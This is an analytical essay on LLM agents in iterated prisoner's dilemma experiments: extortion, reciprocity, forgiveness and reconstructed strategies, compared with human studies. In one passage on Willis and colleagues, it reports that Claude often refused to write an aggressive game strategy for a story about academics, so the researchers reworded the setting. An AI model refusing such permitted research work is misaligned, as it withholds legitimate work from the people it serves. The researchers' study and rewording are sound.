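SODE takes its four partner programs from an experiment in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of the programs. The students weren't told how long the game would last or what kind of partner they had. Payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, or 10 cents per point in the usual 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

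The students cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with generous partners and 34.2 percent with extortionate ones, a human Δ_reg of about 0.34. The gap grew during the match. With generous partners, cooperation rose from 53.0 percent in the first ten rounds to 76.0 percent in the last ten. With extortionate partners, it rose from 30.3 to 39.7 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate partner had stopped cooperating altogether, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous partner.

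The extortioners outscored each group of opponents on average, but they earned only 1.92 (strong) and 2.08 (mild) points a round, while the generous programs earned 2.37 and 2.35. An extortioner depends on the other player's cooperation, and the students withheld it even though doing so lowered their own scores. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often lowered a student's score by about 0.11 points a round and the extortioner's by about 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment and note that the ratio of the two losses, about 2.6 to 1, is close to what experimenters use when they give people an explicit option to fine each other.

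The students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated as the extortionate ones and offered comparable incentives, so a failure to work out that cooperation paid probably doesn't explain why they cooperated less with the extortioners. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the data from the two strong treatments. Cooperation was 31.3 percent overall in the first three rounds. In the last three, it was 85.4 percent with the generous program and 33.3 percent with the extortioner. A simulated learner whose only objective was its own payoff learned to cooperate with both programs. A learner whose objective also included equal outcomes reproduced the students' refusal to cooperate fully with the extortioner.

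People don't always refuse, however. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play the two strong programs, varying the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew they faced a computer. Students who knew this and played 500 rounds cooperated 68.4 percent of the time with the extortioner and 64.5 percent with the generous program. The difference, a Δ_reg of −0.04, was not significant. The extortioner earned 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. In the other three conditions, students cooperated significantly more with the generous program.

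McAvoy and colleagues go too far in citing this experiment as showing that the difference disappears when people know that they face a computer. It disappeared only when they also played a long match, and informed students who played only 60 rounds still favoured the generous program. There is no single human score to compare an LLM with, because the human Δ_reg was about 0.34 for people who didn't know what they were facing and roughly zero for people who knew and had time to learn. SODE's agents play 30 rounds without being told about the program, which is closer to Hilbe's setting. The shorter match leaves less time for the gap to open, so a human benchmark for SODE would probably be somewhat below 0.34.

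### When refusal makes sense

Press and Dyson note that if the extortioner can notice resistance and change its strategy, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Rejecting a bad offer may then bring a better one. But if the extortioner has set its strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", resisting it achieves nothing.

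By a rough calculation, an agent should refuse to cooperate with the strong extortioner for the first 5 of 30 rounds if the chance that this makes the extortioner give in is better than about one in six. Using the long-run payoffs, the agent loses about 0.91 points a round by refusing, or 4.5 in total. If the extortioner then gives in and both players cooperate for the remaining 25 rounds, the agent gets 3 points a round instead of 1.91, a gain of about 27. If the extortioner doesn't give in, the agent should cooperate anyway and accept 1.91 points a round.

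An agent that followed this plan against both extortioners would cooperate with them in 25 of 30 rounds and with generous partners in all 30, giving a Δ_reg of only 0.17. Refusing to cooperate for the whole match is justified only if it brings some benefit outside the match, such as a reputation for not giving in or the chance to move to another partner. SODE's two-player test offers neither, so a moderate score may reflect better judgement than a very high one.

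Studies in which people play both sides suggest that resisting extortion often works. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that participants tried to extort their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down after these attempts. Refusal may also shape what partners learn over longer periods. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation only about 6 percent of the time. When one of them pursued equal payoffs first and a high joint payoff second, the pair usually ended up cooperating. Pursuing fairness alone led to equal but low payoffs, and pursuing the joint payoff alone led to exploitation.

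Refusing to give in to extortion is much less effective if the extortioner can find a more compliant partner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* includes a treatment in which a player in a stronger position could have a partner replaced. Players who used this position to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that people also keep extorting despite resistance when they get extra money for being more competitive.

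An LLM agent that bargains with another company's software should probably resist when someone at that company is watching the results, when its own company can switch to another partner, or when other partners will hear how it behaved. If the software can't be changed and there is no alternative partner, the agent should take whatever gain is available. A good test would vary these conditions and check whether the agent adjusts. SODE holds them constant, so it can show whether an agent refuses, but not whether it refuses under the right conditions.

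### SODE's results model by model

Over all its matches with the four partners, each model made 6,000 choices.

| Player | Type | Δ_reg | ρ_drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
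| Hilbe and colleagues' students (60 rounds) | People | +0.34 | not reported |

Δ_reg and ρ_drop put the five models in the same order, so on this evidence ρ_drop adds little to the ranking. The two groups overlap on both scores, with Gemma scoring higher than Olmo each time. Qwen and Olmo, both reasoning models, differ by 0.51 on Δ_reg and 0.84 on ρ_drop, while the group averages differ by only 0.32 and 0.56.

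DeepSeek's Δ_reg is almost exactly that of the students, while Qwen's is well above it. If resemblance to people is the standard, as Jung and colleagues intend, then Qwen overshoots and DeepSeek comes closest, although neither comparison is exact because the students played twice as many rounds. (For people, the closest thing to ρ_drop is that the students cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0 percent after it had defected. That difference, 0.59, ignores what the students themselves had done.)

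Qwen's Δ_reg is also surprisingly low given its ρ_drop of 0.93. That ρ_drop means Qwen cooperated at least 93 percent of the time after CC and at most 7 percent of the time after CD. A player who did this and opened with cooperation would stay in mutual cooperation with a generous partner for a long time, and should get a Δ_reg much closer to tit-for-tat's 0.89. Jung and colleagues report that Qwen's cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly, so the shortfall must come mainly from its games with generous partners. Qwen evidently failed to start cooperating with some of them, or to resume cooperating after a lapse. When the prompt included the reminder to think about the whole game, Qwen's Δ_reg rose while its ρ_drop hardly changed, which fits this explanation.

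It is also unclear how far Qwen's refusals are a response to being exploited. In some of the reasoning it wrote before choosing, Qwen compared the expected points from a single round, a comparison that favours defection against any partner. An agent that defects because it ignores the future can behave the same way against an extortioner as one that objects to unfair treatment. The two should behave differently with a generous partner, and Qwen fell short with that kind of partner.

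Llama's negative scores are the strangest, and "passive compliance" does not explain them. An agent that puts up with everything cooperates equally after CC and CD, so it would score zero on both measures. Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortioners than with generous partners. That is close to the reverse of reciprocity, and it loses points with generous partners, with whom steady cooperation would have earned 3 a round. Gemma leaned mildly towards retaliation, cooperating slightly less after exploitation. Averaging the two models gives a ρ_drop of −0.07, which hides this difference and makes instruction-tuned models look indifferent to exploitation.

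Jung and colleagues give no error margins for these scores. Rounds within a match depend on one another, so it is safest to treat each match as one observation, which gives 100 observations for each kind of partner. In the worst case, where a model cooperates throughout some matches and not at all in others, the standard error of Δ_reg would be about 0.07. Even then, the scores for Qwen and DeepSeek are clearly above zero. Those for Olmo and Gemma might not be, and Llama's −0.12 is borderline.

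### Retaliation without forgiveness

Earlier tests of LLMs had found strong retaliation. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every remaining round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Such a player would score very well on ρ_drop, but it behaves like grim trigger, so one mistake by a well-meaning partner would end its cooperation permanently.

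The researchers recognised that GPT-4's behaviour might be good play. If a partner will always cooperate from now on and the number of rounds is known, defecting earns the most. So they told GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it began cooperating again in round 3. GPT-4 could forgive, but only when the prompt gave it a reason to read the defection as an accident. SODE's prompt doesn't mention mistakes, so its agents have to decide for themselves whether a defection was an accident, a punishment or part of a plan.

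*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports something similar for a GPT model whose prompt described it as concerned with fairness. Two such players cooperated with each other almost all the time. But when the fair player cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperated in the next round only about 2 percent of the time. When it was paired with a player described as selfish, overall cooperation fell below 20 percent. These figures imply a ρ_drop close to 1, higher than that of any model in SODE, yet the fair player rarely returned to cooperation after mutual defection.

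Retaliation and forgiveness therefore need separate scores. Fontana and colleagues used five, which they took mostly from Axelrod's account of successful strategies:

| Trait | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nice | Whether the player avoids being the first to defect |
| Retaliatory | How often it answers an unprovoked defection with an immediate one |
| Forgiving | How readily it returns to cooperation after the opponent's defections, with a deduction for rejecting offers of peace |
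| Troublemaking | How often it defects although the opponent has just cooperated |
| Emulative | How often it copies the opponent's last move |

The researchers increased the probability that a random opponent would cooperate from 0 to 1 in steps. At each step, every model played 100 matches, with the last ten rounds in its prompt. This gives a curve of each model's responses across the range of probabilities, whereas SODE uses only two kinds of partner.

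The three models responded very differently to how often their opponent cooperated. Llama 2 rarely cooperated until its opponent did so more than 40 percent of the time, and its cooperation rose fairly steeply as the opponent's rate went from 60 to 70 percent. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated 20 to 40 percent of the time even with opponents that mostly defected, and did not quite reach full cooperation with one that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with any opponent that ever defected, and nearly 100 percent of the time with one that never did.

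Llama 3 treated a partner who occasionally defected much like a hostile one. It kept defecting on opponents who had just cooperated, and rarely forgave. In a test with only the two extreme opponents, it would have appeared highly responsive. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving as their opponents became friendlier, but they also retaliated less. None of the three models was nice, retaliatory and forgiving at once under any condition, the combination Axelrod credited for tit-for-tat's success.

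In both Fontana's test and SODE's, an agent looks well adapted when it cooperates with friendly partners and defects on hostile ones. This has little to do with payoff, because the pattern is not the best reply to any partner in either test. Constant defection earns the most against Fontana's random opponent, and steady cooperation earns the most against SODE's partners. The pattern is still reasonable for an agent that doesn't yet know what kind of partner it has.

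### Does it matter whether the partner stays?

Researchers can also test direct reciprocity by varying how long an agent keeps the same partner, instead of how the partner behaves. According to game theory, an agent should defect if its partner changes every round, but cooperating can be the better choice if the partner stays.

People partly follow this advice. In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, participants cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses these results as its human comparison. Raina Gao and Tristan Raffo gave five small open-weight models the same payoffs and called the two choices "blue" and "yellow" to disguise the prisoner's dilemma.

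Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell from 93 percent with a fixed partner to 88 percent with changing ones, the largest drop of any model but much smaller than the 28-point drop among people. Falcon 7B stayed above 87 percent in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-mini-MoE cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi-mini-MoE rising from 28 to 50 percent.

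These results suggest a failure of reciprocity but don't quite establish one. Qwen scored 300 points in 100 rounds of constant cooperation, which is possible only if its partner also cooperated every time, so the experiment didn't test whether it would tolerate a defector. In the "changing partners" condition, the model was told that its opponent kept changing, but it actually faced a single agent without memory. The prompt also left out the history of play with a particular opponent, so the two conditions differed in the information available as well as in the description of the partner. Each model was also told that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have made all of them less likely to try to calculate one.

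The models' indifference may also be largely due to their size and age. Four of the five much larger models that Pal and colleagues tested did respond to the prospect of future rounds, which the small models seem to ignore. The studies used different wording and games, so size is only the most likely explanation.

### Newer models and changing partners

Tests of more capable models mostly use simpler partners. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered LLM agents in a tournament with 240 classical strategies, and the agents matched and sometimes beat the best of them. The agents were generally nice, responded to provocation and showed some generosity, so later models can show the combination that Fontana and colleagues never saw in the older models they tested.

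That study also had opponents switch strategy mid-match, and found that the LLM agents adapted quickly. A switch is a stronger test of adaptation than SODE's, because the agent has to give up a conclusion that was correct earlier. It also tests whether the agent keeps adapting after the opening rounds, which a high Δ_reg does not establish. Extortioners open with a defection and generous partners with cooperation, so a model can get a high Δ_reg by judging in the first two rounds whether its partner is friendly and never revising that judgment. Such a model would do badly with a partner that changed strategy after round 15.

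In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how the prompt affects cooperation. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against four fixed partners (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect), with 30 ten-round matches per condition. They gave a model the same strategic personality in two formats, one plain and one descriptive. For GPT-5.2, switching formats changed the cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points across the four partners.

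That is nearly as large as the difference that Hilbe's students made between generous and extortionate partners. A change of wording that raised cooperation with both kinds of partner equally would leave Δ_reg unchanged. But a prompt that makes an agent cooperate almost always, or almost never, leaves little room for a difference between partners, so a Δ_reg near zero might reflect the wording more than the model. Repeating SODE's partner test under several prompts would show how much the spread between its five models depends on the wording.

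## Reconstructing an agent's whole strategy

Matches between cooperative models leave most of each model's strategy unobserved, so Pal and colleagues asked each model for its next move after every possible outcome of the previous round.

### Five questions, fifty answers each

The prompt describes an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds and lists the points for each combination of the neutrally labelled options L (cooperate) and R (defect). It then gives both agents' choices in the previous round and instructs the model to answer with a single letter and no explanation. A separate prompt covers the opening move. Each call is a new conversation, so the prompt may list R as the model's previous choice even though the model has not yet made one.

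Each model answered each of the five questions 50 times. The share of L answers to each question estimates one of the five probabilities in the model's memory-one strategy. In pairs such as CD, the model's own move comes first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
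| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

Claude's strategy, *Forgiver*, differs from tit-for-tat only in that it cooperates after mutual defection. The five models hardly differ while both players are cooperating. They differ most after exploiting a partner. Claude and Llama go back to cooperating, Gemini and GPT-4o keep defecting, and GPT-5 does each almost equally often.

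The strategy names in the last column are approximate. Gemini's cooperation rate of 0.42 after mutual defection is closer to grim trigger's 0 than to win-stay lose-shift's 1, and Pal and colleagues label very similar numbers "grim trigger" in another experiment. The rate is based on only 50 answers, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.56.

### From five probabilities to a payoff

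With the probabilities in hand, anyone can work out how a strategy would do against an opponent it has never met. Take Gemini against a partner who always defects. After the first round, the previous outcome is always CD or DD. Gemini never cooperates after CD and cooperates 42 percent of the time after DD, so its long-run cooperation rate c must satisfy

c = 0 × c + 0.42 × (1 − c)

This gives c = 0.42/1.42, or about 0.30. Gemini earns 0 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.70. The defector earns 5 and 1 respectively, an average of 2.18.

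Gemini's opening move makes no difference to that result, but against GPT-4o it decides the match. If Gemini opens with cooperation, which happens 82 percent of the time, both models cooperate from then on and earn 3 points a round. If it opens with defection, GPT-4o defects in every later round, and Gemini is back in the situation above. The expected payoffs are

Gemini: 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 2.59

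GPT-4o: 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.18 = 2.85

Pal and colleagues report the same two figures for matches that last 100 rounds on average.

When both players randomise, the calculation has to follow all four outcomes. Let M be the four-by-four table of chances of moving from each outcome to each other one. If the agent cooperates with probability p after CC and its partner with probability q, for example, the chance that CC follows CC is pq. Let v hold the chances of the four outcomes in the first round and g the agent's points for each. The expected payoff per round is then

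(1 − δ) × v × (I − δM)⁻¹ × g

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all the rounds, weighting each by the chance that the match lasts that long.

The same arithmetic for all five models against a constant defector gives these long-run results:

| Model | Cooperation rate | Model's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.50 | 3.00 |
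| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 0.57 | 2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0.70 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude and GPT-5 give a constant defector 3 points a round, exactly what they give a partner who always cooperates.

### Partners and rivals

Game theorists call a strategy a *partner* if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is in Nash equilibrium with that copy. This means no opponent can get more than 3 points a round against it. A *rival*, such as always defect, never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. Testing whether a memory-one strategy is a partner or a rival takes only 32 opponents, one for each way of filling the five entries with zeros and ones, because no other opponent can do better than the best of these.

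In an endless game, all five models' strategies are partners. GPT-4o's is also a rival, because an opponent can exploit it only once, and a one-time lead of 5 points has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds. In games that last 100 rounds on average, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still partners, and none is a rival.

Claude narrowly fails. It cooperates every second round against a constant defector, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages exactly 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But getting the 5 first is a slight advantage in a game that will end at some point, and it raises the defector's average to 3.01. GPT-5 fails for the same reason, while Gemini fails because it sometimes opens with defection, even against its own copy. Pal and colleagues also tested a million random memory-one opponents in these 100-round games. About 2 percent of them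 earned more against Claude than Claude earns against itself. The share was 0.8 percent for GPT-5 and below 0.01 percent for Gemini.

Fifty answers also can't establish that a model is a partner, since a partner must cooperate after CC with a probability of exactly 1. A model that cooperated 98 percent of the time would still cooperate in all 50 answers in about a third of such tests. If two copies of it played each other, one would defect roughly once every 25 rounds, and their payoffs would then depend heavily on the three probabilities of cooperating after a round with a defection.

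### Raising the price of cooperation

Pal and colleagues repeated the five questions with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 10 + x for exploiting and x for mutual defection. A player who cooperates therefore gives up x points, whatever the partner does. They tried every whole-number value of x from 0, where a player's own choice has no effect on its points, to 10, where mutual defection earns as many points as mutual cooperation. In theory, a strategy should become less tolerant as x rises.

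GPT-5 mostly follows this advice. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated in 50 of 50 answers at x = 0, 16 at x = 5 and 11 at x = 9. Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 50 to 5 over the same range. GPT-4o played win-stay lose-shift when cooperating meant giving up almost no payoff, and something close to grim trigger from x = 2 onwards. Llama's answers are harder to interpret. After being exploited, it cooperated in 50 answers at x = 0, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3 and 47 at x = 10, where there was nothing left to gain from cooperating.

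Claude gave the same pattern of answers at every value of x from 0 to 9, which lets a constant defector exploit it when x is high. Against Claude's strategy, Forgiver, a constant defector alternates between earning 10 + x and x, for an average of 5 + x. This is more than the 10 points from mutual cooperation once x is above 5. In Pal and colleagues' equilibrium tests, Claude's strategy was likewise a partner in the endless game up to x = 5, but not at 6 through 9. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5, half of what Claude would get by defecting too.

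### A second round of memory

Some models' strategies changed a great deal, Claude's most clearly, when Pal and colleagues showed them the last two rounds instead of just one. When Claude saw only that it had exploited its partner in the last round, it always cooperated. When it also saw that both had cooperated in the round before, it cooperated in 0 of 50 answers. It also defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it one round earlier.

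The reconstruction from Claude's one-round answers predicts that two copies will average 2.5 points per round after a single accident. With one more round in the prompt, Claude's answers instead predict a four-round cycle in which both defect, one defects alone, both defect again and then the other defects alone. The copies then average 1.75 points per round, halfway between the original prediction and the 1 point they would get from permanent mutual defection.

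Llama moved in the opposite direction. It had cooperated in 13 of 50 answers after being exploited, but it cooperated in 38 when the prompt also showed mutual cooperation in the round before that, and in 0 after two exploitations in a row. In a practically endless game, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 qualify as partners based on their two-round answers. Llama, which had qualified as a partner even in the 100-round games, is no longer in equilibrium with its own copy, and neither is Gemini.

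"Grim trigger" also overstates what GPT-4o's answers to the five questions show. A grim trigger player never forgives a defection, but a player that sees only one round can't know about earlier defections. When GPT-4o was shown two rounds, and its partner had exploited it in the first but both had cooperated in the second, it cooperated in 43 of 50 answers. A grim trigger player would have defected in all 50.

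The two-round experiment contains an accidental test of wording as well. A model in round two has only one past round to look at, as in the main experiment, but the prompt now speaks of "the first round" and "the second round" instead of "the previous round" and "a new round". After mutual defection, Gemini's cooperative answers dropped from 21 to 4 out of 50, while Llama's rose from 28 to 50. Perhaps it matters to the models that the game has only just begun. Still, the payoffs and the past moves were the same. (Adding a sentence about the chance of stopping, or about the goal, can also replace one strategy with another.)

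The ten-round matches in which every model cooperated throughout tested only the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation. The answers about the other three probabilities, which account for nearly all the differences between the models, remain untested in play.

### Counting responses in tournaments

Researchers can also estimate the probabilities from actual games, provided that some opponents defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered LLMs in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the prompt stated, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The models saw up to 20 past moves and wrote down their reasoning before choosing. From round two onwards, the researchers calculated the proportion of times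 a model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They call these four rates a "strategic fingerprint".

In a tournament with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini was the most likely to retaliate and exploit. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving, and Claude was the most forgiving. All three cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves, so their overall cooperation rates showed little of these differences.

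Pal and colleagues object that such counts are cumulative statistics, not the strategy itself, because the models could react to much more than the last round. For example, suppose an agent overlooks the first defection in a match and punishes every later one with a single defection. Its cooperation rate after CD is 100 percent against a partner who exploits it once, but 20 percent against a partner who exploits it five times, although the agent follows the same rule. Gemini's written reasons suggest that it does react to earlier rounds. One of them cites the opponent's two defections and one cooperation over the match so far as evidence that another defection is likely.

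Pal and colleagues' own method has the reverse problem. Their five probabilities describe a model that sees only one round, and few working agents would have so little information. A fingerprint describes the agent with its usual memory, though only with the players it faced.

Some fingerprints are also based on very little data. In the tournament with a 75 percent chance of stopping after each round, matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so three quarters of all decisions were opening moves. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 percent of its moves there and GPT-4o mini in 95.7 percent, but these figures mostly show how the two models open a match. Gemini can hardly ever have reached mutual cooperation (CC), so its cooperation rate after CC in that tournament is unreliable.

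*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* applies a simpler version of this count to 25 models. Their overall cooperation rates run from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The study then calculates how often each model cooperates after its opponent has cooperated and after its opponent has defected, ignoring the model's own last move, and sorts the models into types:

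| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocal |

The contrast between Claude and GPT-5 Nano is large enough to withstand most objections, but the distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is not well supported. Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after its partner defects, so a forgiveness rate near zero doesn't indicate a grudge. An agent holds a grudge if it keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperation, and these two rates can't distinguish that from ordinary reluctance to cooperate. The labels also don't consistently match the rates, since Gemini 3 Pro (2.8 percent)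 is labelled a grudge-holder while GPT-4.1, which forgives less often, is not.

The rates also pool ten different games, including public goods games and one about whether to go to a bar that may be overcrowded. Nine of the more capable models faced only programmed opponents, playing each one once per game. The other 16 models also played one another. Part of the difference between two models' rates may therefore come from the opponents they faced.

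The strategy a study finds can depend heavily on its method, as the results for Llama 3.3 70B show. In response to Pal and colleagues' questions, it cooperates at least 98 percent of the time after its partner has cooperated, and 26 or 56 percent of the time after a defection, depending on its own last move. In the 25-model study, it looks like a contrarian that rarely cooperates with anyone. The prompts in that study specified ten rounds and included the whole history, and the study also used a higher temperature and mixed several games. Any of these differences could be responsible, but neither study varies them one at a time, so it is too early to call Llama either generous or contrarian.

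### Strategies in words and code

Researchers can ask the model to write down its strategy rather than infer it themselves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in plain language. Some prompts described the game directly, some added a round of self-criticism and revision, and some disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt type. GPT-4o then turned all of them into Python functions. The researchers checked the code by hand, fixed bugs where the intention was clear and replaced the strategy where it wasn't.

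A program can use the entire history, so this method also works for strategies with long memory. Many of the strategies looked for patterns in the opponent's moves, and Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. Five probabilities could not represent either behaviour. Running the code for thousands of rounds also takes little compute, and a company can read and test it before using it.

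Willis and colleagues first checked whether the strategies did what the prompts asked for. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in nearly every round, while its aggressive strategies did so in 30 percent of rounds. The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. These figures are averages over 25 programs, and the researchers don't guarantee that every "aggressive" program is aggressive.

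They then gave every move a 10 percent chance of flipping by accident. The average score of Claude's cooperative strategies against one another fell from a nearly perfect 2.99 points a round to 2.07. With that many accidents, two players who always try to cooperate would still average 2.89, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Most of Claude's loss therefore comes from how its programs react to accidents, and matches without accidents would not have revealed this.

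The main weakness of this method is that a program may not accurately represent the model's strategy. GPT-4o wrote the code for both models, so Claude's programs are GPT-4o's interpretation of what Claude wrote, with human corrections. The request also affects what a model will write. Claude often refused to produce an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

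Willis and colleagues chose written strategies partly because earlier work had found that LLMs play poorly move by move, sometimes failing to notice that an opponent is copying them. If so, a model may well describe a better strategy than it would play. This doesn't matter to a company that deploys the program, but one that deploys the model itself would need to have the model play the same opponents move by move and compare its choices with the program's. Willis and colleagues did not make this comparison.

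## Time horizon, memory and step-by-step reasoning

A player who defects in a repeated game gains points now and may lose cooperation later, so the right choice depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

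R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so below 0.5 no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round.

Tit-for-tat punishes less and therefore needs a longer future. A player can defect on it once, accept one round of punishment and go back to cooperating. This gains 2 points now and costs 3 points in the next round, so it pays unless δ is at least 2/3. The table shows expected totals against tit-for-tat:

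| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

### Stopping probabilities

Pal and colleagues tested whether LLMs take this into account by replacing the phrase about "several rounds" in their prompt with a stated stopping probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, so δ ranged from 0.99 down to 0.5. In theory, strategies should become less tolerant as δ falls.

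Gemini and GPT-5 moved in that direction. Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. Claude and Llama kept the same strategy whatever the number was. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell without a clear trend.

But the models that responded to δ did not end up with better strategies. With this prompt, Llama always played grim trigger, which is in equilibrium with its own copy at all four values of δ, including exactly 0.5. Neither Gemini's strategy nor GPT-5's was in equilibrium at any of the four values. Not responding to δ hurt Claude more than Llama because Claude kept playing Forgiver, which returns to cooperation after every mutual defection. At δ = 0.5, a constant defector expects 7.3 points against Forgiver, while a cooperator expects 6. Forgiver expects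 0.7 points against the defector, a third of what it would get by defecting too.

None of the four values is below the threshold, so this experiment can't show whether a model stops cooperating when cooperation is no longer worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75 percent chance of stopping falls below the threshold. In theory, players should defect there. Gemini 2.5 Flash played roughly that way, while GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated.

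### When both players know the last round

In a game of known length, by backward induction, both players should defect from the start. This argument assumes that each player is self-interested and confident that the other will follow the same reasoning. Even a small doubt about the other player can make it rational to cooperate at first.

Take a 30-round game in which each player either plays grim trigger or always defects. Grim trigger earns 90 points against another grim-trigger player and 29 against a constant defector. Always defecting earns 34 and 30. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, the two choices are equally good when

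90p + 29(1 − p) = 34p + 30(1 − p)

This gives p = 1/57, or less than 2 percent. In a ten-round game the break-even probability is 1/17, or about 6 percent.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) report that this break-even probability predicts first-round cooperation better than the number of rounds does. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each match. First-round cooperation was about the same in two of their conditions that had different lengths but the same break-even probability. This counts against the common view that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds.

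With experience, people learn to use *threshold strategies*, in which they cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players' first matches fitted such a strategy. By the last match, more than three quarters did in all but one condition. If a partner plans to start defecting in round 7, the best reply is to start in round 6, so thresholds gradually move earlier.

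The process is slow, however. In the eight-round condition most favourable to cooperation, the round in which cooperation most often broke down, leaving out round 1, came about one round earlier with every ten matches, while first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 matches. In the simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent in that condition, but it soon fell below 10 percent in the other three.

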